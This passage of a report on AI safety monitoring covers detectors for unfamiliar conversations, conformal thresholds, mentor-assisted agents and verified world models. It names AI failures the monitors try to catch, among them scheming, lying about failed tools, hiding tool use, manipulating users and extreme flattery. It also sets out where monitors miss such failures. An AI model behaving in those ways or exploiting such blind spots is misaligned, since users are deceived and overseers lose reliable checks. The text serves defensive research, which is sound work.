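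With k = 3, the bounds for all forbidden answers of 20 tokens add up to about 10^18 times the total probability that G assigns to them, so the sum is a meaningful limit only if that probability is below 10^−18. Emde and colleagues call the full sum intractable, so they certify the worst case in a finite sample instead. The guarantee therefore covers every input but not every output. Whether G would give a low probability to an untested forbidden answer depends on how G extrapolates. That is probably easier to study than how L extrapolates, since G is small and its developer knows all its training data.

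An answer can also be on topic and still be unsafe. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" are both medical answers, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Because G doesn't take the prompt as input, it can also accept an answer that fits the domain but not the question. In their example, a tax assistant may correctly reply "once a year" to a question about tax reports, and the same reply could pass when someone asks how often to shower. Fine-tuning L to repeat the subject in its answer would help with this problem, but it wouldn't help G distinguish opposite meanings.

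The rejected good answers probably concern unusual medical questions more often than common ones, because G has seen little text like them. If so, a patient with a rare disease would get a refusal where the unprotected model might have given a good answer or a dangerous one.

### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

A general assistant has no narrow domain, so a guide model for it would have to learn from almost everything. Developers can instead add an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how unusual a conversation is, and block or review the most unusual conversations.

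Feng and colleagues built their benchmark, MOOD, to test this idea. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data for their own classifiers, because commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one they haven't seen. A language model that checked samples of the training data for the seven kinds usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives.

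They then added a detector's score to the classifier's, choosing the weight without using any of the held-back failures. They set the alarm threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The table shows how many failures a 9-billion-parameter classifier caught on its own and with two detectors, one based on perplexity and one on Mahalanobis distance.

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
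|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages also include a test set of familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors helped most with failures that the classifier already partly recognised, and hardly helped with the three kinds it almost always missed.

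The perplexity detector averages over the whole conversation, which may explain why it misses lies about tools. Only a few tokens in such a conversation are surprising, and hundreds of ordinary ones bring the average down. Taking the highest score from five classifiers did not help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Still, detectors improved results with little extra compute. The best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger without a detector.

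Even a monitor that caught 39.2% of unfamiliar failures would produce many false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such a failure and the monitor flagged 1% of harmless conversations, reviewers would see about 255 false alarms for each failure caught.

Developers could also train classifiers on more kinds of failure and hope that they generalise to new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on six of the seven kinds and testing it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six classifiers with one extra kind each and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The classifier trained on all six kinds together was much better at finding hidden tool use and scheming, but for most of the other kinds there was little difference. More varied training data therefore sometimes helps a classifier generalise, but developers could not rely on it to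 catch the next new kind of failure.

### Learning only what safe text looks like

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, T3, that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful examples. Three existing models turn each text into a vector, and T3 measures where a new text lies relative to its nearest neighbours, for example whether it is close to any safe prompt. T3 flags the text if these measurements would be unusual for a safe one.

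Ganguly and colleagues compare detectors by the share of safe text each one wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful examples. On a collection of offensive tweets, the better version of T3 flagged 2% of safe text, compared with 52% for the best competitor. The same version did much worse on attacks and harmful requests, flagging 17% of safe text on AdvBench and 45% to 88% on five other test sets, although the competing methods often did badly on these too.

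T3's excellent results on tweets may overstate how well it recognises harm. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from Ganguly and colleagues' own collection of instructions, so a detector that only separated tweets from instructions would have scored well. After training on safe English text, T3 also detected harmful text about equally well in more than 14 languages, but some of that text may have looked unusual because of its language. The Swahili conversations in MOOD show how serious this problem can be.

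There is also evidence that T3 detects more than style. It caught 95% of one set of attacks that rephrase harmful requests as an innocent student's questions, while flagging only 4.4% of safe text. But T3 and every other method Ganguly and colleagues tried did no better than guessing on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that sometimes differed by a single word. Some of the "safe" answers in that dataset contained long lists of profanities. They conclude that T3 works only if the safe examples really are safe and differ enough from harmful text, and they suggest other methods for cases near the boundary between safe and harmful.

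### Why detectors have the same problem

A detector learns what is normal from a finite sample, so it also has to extrapolate. It can raise a false alarm when an input differs from the sample in a way that doesn't matter, and miss a failure when the input differs in a way it never learned to represent.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, show both kinds of error. They built detectors that read a model's internal activations and learn only from safe data, and tested them and several older methods on six language models. At thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers, the best such detector for each model caught 36% to 73% of unsafe ones. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. The comparison favours the probe, because developers lack labelled examples when a failure is new.

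Chen and colleagues then added harmless text from two domains that the detectors hadn't seen. They scored how well each detector separated unsafe text from harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of their own detectors scored between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models. On three of them it scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. After they adjusted its scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, it scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Twenty Swahili examples similarly improved the Mahalanobis detector. But this kind of adjustment requires someone to notice the new domain and collect examples from it first.

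A model's internal features may provide a better signal. *At the Edge of Understanding* finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into recognisable parts. In the paper's toy model, nearly 30% more features became active when every word contained a typo. The paper measures unfamiliarity by combining how unusual the active features are with how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

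On text with typos in a fifth of the words, the absolute correlation between this measure and Mahalanobis distance was below 0.09. Two reasonable detectors can therefore rank the same inputs almost independently, so using both might catch more than using either alone.

A model can recognise an odd input and still respond badly to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* tests commercial models on exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested it had noticed the typos. Noticing them would have helped more if the model had asked the user to check the question.

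Developers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on familiar traffic, but not how often it misses failures that nobody has seen, because they have no sample of those failures. Adding another model to watch the detector would not solve this, because developers could not measure how often that model misses such failures either.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee for any model or detector, however badly it extrapolates. In place of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The developer needs n calibration examples with known answers, and a score for how poorly an answer fits a question. For a target of 1 − α, the method finds the calibration score ranked

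⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new question, it returns every answer whose score is no higher. The probability that this set contains the correct answer is then at least 1 − α. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets may be too large to be useful.

A developer can use the same reasoning to set the alarm threshold of a safety monitor. Suppose the developer has 99 unsafe conversations and puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest suspicion score among them. If the next unsafe conversation comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the monitor catches it with 95% probability, regardless of how the monitor works.

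The guarantee requires the old and new conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but conversations from before and after a distribution shift generally are not. The guarantee can then fail, as the Mahalanobis monitor's false alarms on Swahili conversations show.

Like an average failure rate, the guarantee can hide failures concentrated in one kind of input, such as conversations in Yoruba. A separate threshold for Yoruba would fix this, but it would need its own calibration examples, which are hard to find for rare inputs.

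Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes in a known way. Their method applies importance weights to the calibration examples and the new input when ranking them. It requires that the correct answer for a given input stay the same.

The monitor becomes less useful as the new input's weight grows. If the 99 old examples each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 6, the new one makes up 6/105 of the total, or 5.7%. That is more than the 5% of misses allowed, so the monitor must flag the input whatever its score to keep the guarantee. An input that never occurs in the calibration data has no finite weight, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Conformal prediction therefore works well when familiar inputs appear in new but known proportions, but it cannot certify behaviour on a new kind of input.

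### Agents that ask for help

When a system recognises an unfamiliar situation, it can pass the decision to an expert. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The agent could hand control to an expert, which was another agent trained on the changed levels.

Asking for help improved the results. But detectors that used the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had gone wrong, apparently because that state didn't represent the coin, which the agent had never needed to track in training. In the same line of research, a crude rule worked better than the sophisticated detectors. Under this rule, the agent asked for help after spending a while on a level without solving it. That rule suits a game in which a mistake only wastes time,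 but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, under some conditions, an agent can learn to act safely with a mentor's help. In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, and any action may carry some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The paper gives an algorithm whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls toward zero.

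The result is only as good as the mentor, and it depends on several further assumptions. One is local generalisation, roughly that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. That assumption isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help far too often or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

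The agent must therefore also know in advance a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can come in any order. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make by picking inputs one at a time.

A weaker condition on the class is a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs its policies can label in every possible way. If the class meets only this condition, the inputs must be smooth, meaning that no group of inputs can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. If the limit is 100, a group with a reference probability of one in a million can have a probability of at most one in 10,000 in any round. Smoothness allows a lot of ordinary drift but excludes an attacker who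 keeps sending one strange message.

Local generalisation is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for language. Similar wording can call for opposite responses, so the agent would need to measure similarity by a request's meaning and consequences. The policy class is also a problem, because no one can write down a simple class that is certain to include a sensible person's decisions about every possible message.

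Human reviewers are also scarce. If ChatGPT referred 1% of its 2.5 billion daily messages to people, and each person could judge 500 a day, OpenAI would need 50,000 reviewers working every day. The share of messages referred would have to fall quickly, which requires each reviewer's answer to settle many later cases.

An agent could also stop without asking anyone. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result for an agent that has a safe fallback action instead of a mentor, though under stronger assumptions. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version with language-model agents in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They told the agents that they could quit, and that they should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by about 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

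Letting an agent quit a dangerous task is an easy improvement, but the agent still has to recognise the danger, and quitting has to be safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may cause more harm than one that finishes the job imperfectly.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The most ambitious guarantee would cover the effects of a system's actions on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or another strong form of assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This assurance can also be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

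In a much simplified example, a neural network that nobody understands controls an insulin pump. The specification is that blood glucose must not fall below 4 millimoles per litre. In the world model, a unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 3 millimoles per litre. If the current level is g, any dose of up to (g − 4)/3 units meets the specification, so a verified gate blocks anything larger. At a level of 10, the gate allows at most 2 units, however the network extrapolates.

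But if a patient is unusually sensitive and each unit lowers the level by 5, a permitted dose of 2 units takes it from 10 to zero. The proof is still correct because it only concerns the world model, which is wrong about this patient. The main objection to the proposal is that the verifier checks the system against a world model and a specification that nobody has verified. Errors in the world model are most likely where there is little data, such as on rare patients.

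The total risk is at most the risk that the verifier allows plus the probability that the world model or specification is wrong in some relevant way. If the proof limits failures to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance of such an error, the developer can only claim a limit of about 1%. Reducing that 1% requires evidence about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework partly addresses this problem by letting a world model predict a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one. They recommend such conservative estimates where feasible. If the pump's designers had assumed a fall of up to 6 per unit, the gate would have allowed only 1 unit, which is safe for the sensitive patient but may be too little for others. The verifier can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on a single guess. A world model needs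 only enough detail for its purpose, so the pump's model can leave out the weather.

Experts can also debate an explicit assumption, such as a fall of at most 3 per unit, and test it on patients before anyone uses the pump, which they can't do with an assumption hidden among a network's billions of parameters. Operators could compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch the system off when the two disagree. But this check is another detector of unfamiliar situations, and it may react only after the first harmful dose.

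For pumps, power grids and other systems with a few measurable quantities, this reply is fairly convincing, because engineers know a lot about the relevant limits. For a general assistant, the harm often depends on what a reader does with an answer, so the world model would have to include how people respond to advice, and the specification would have to define harm well enough for a verifier to check it. Conservative estimates do not solve this, since some reader could use almost any useful answer about medicine or chemistry in a way that contributes to harm, and a sufficiently cautious verifier would block all such answers.
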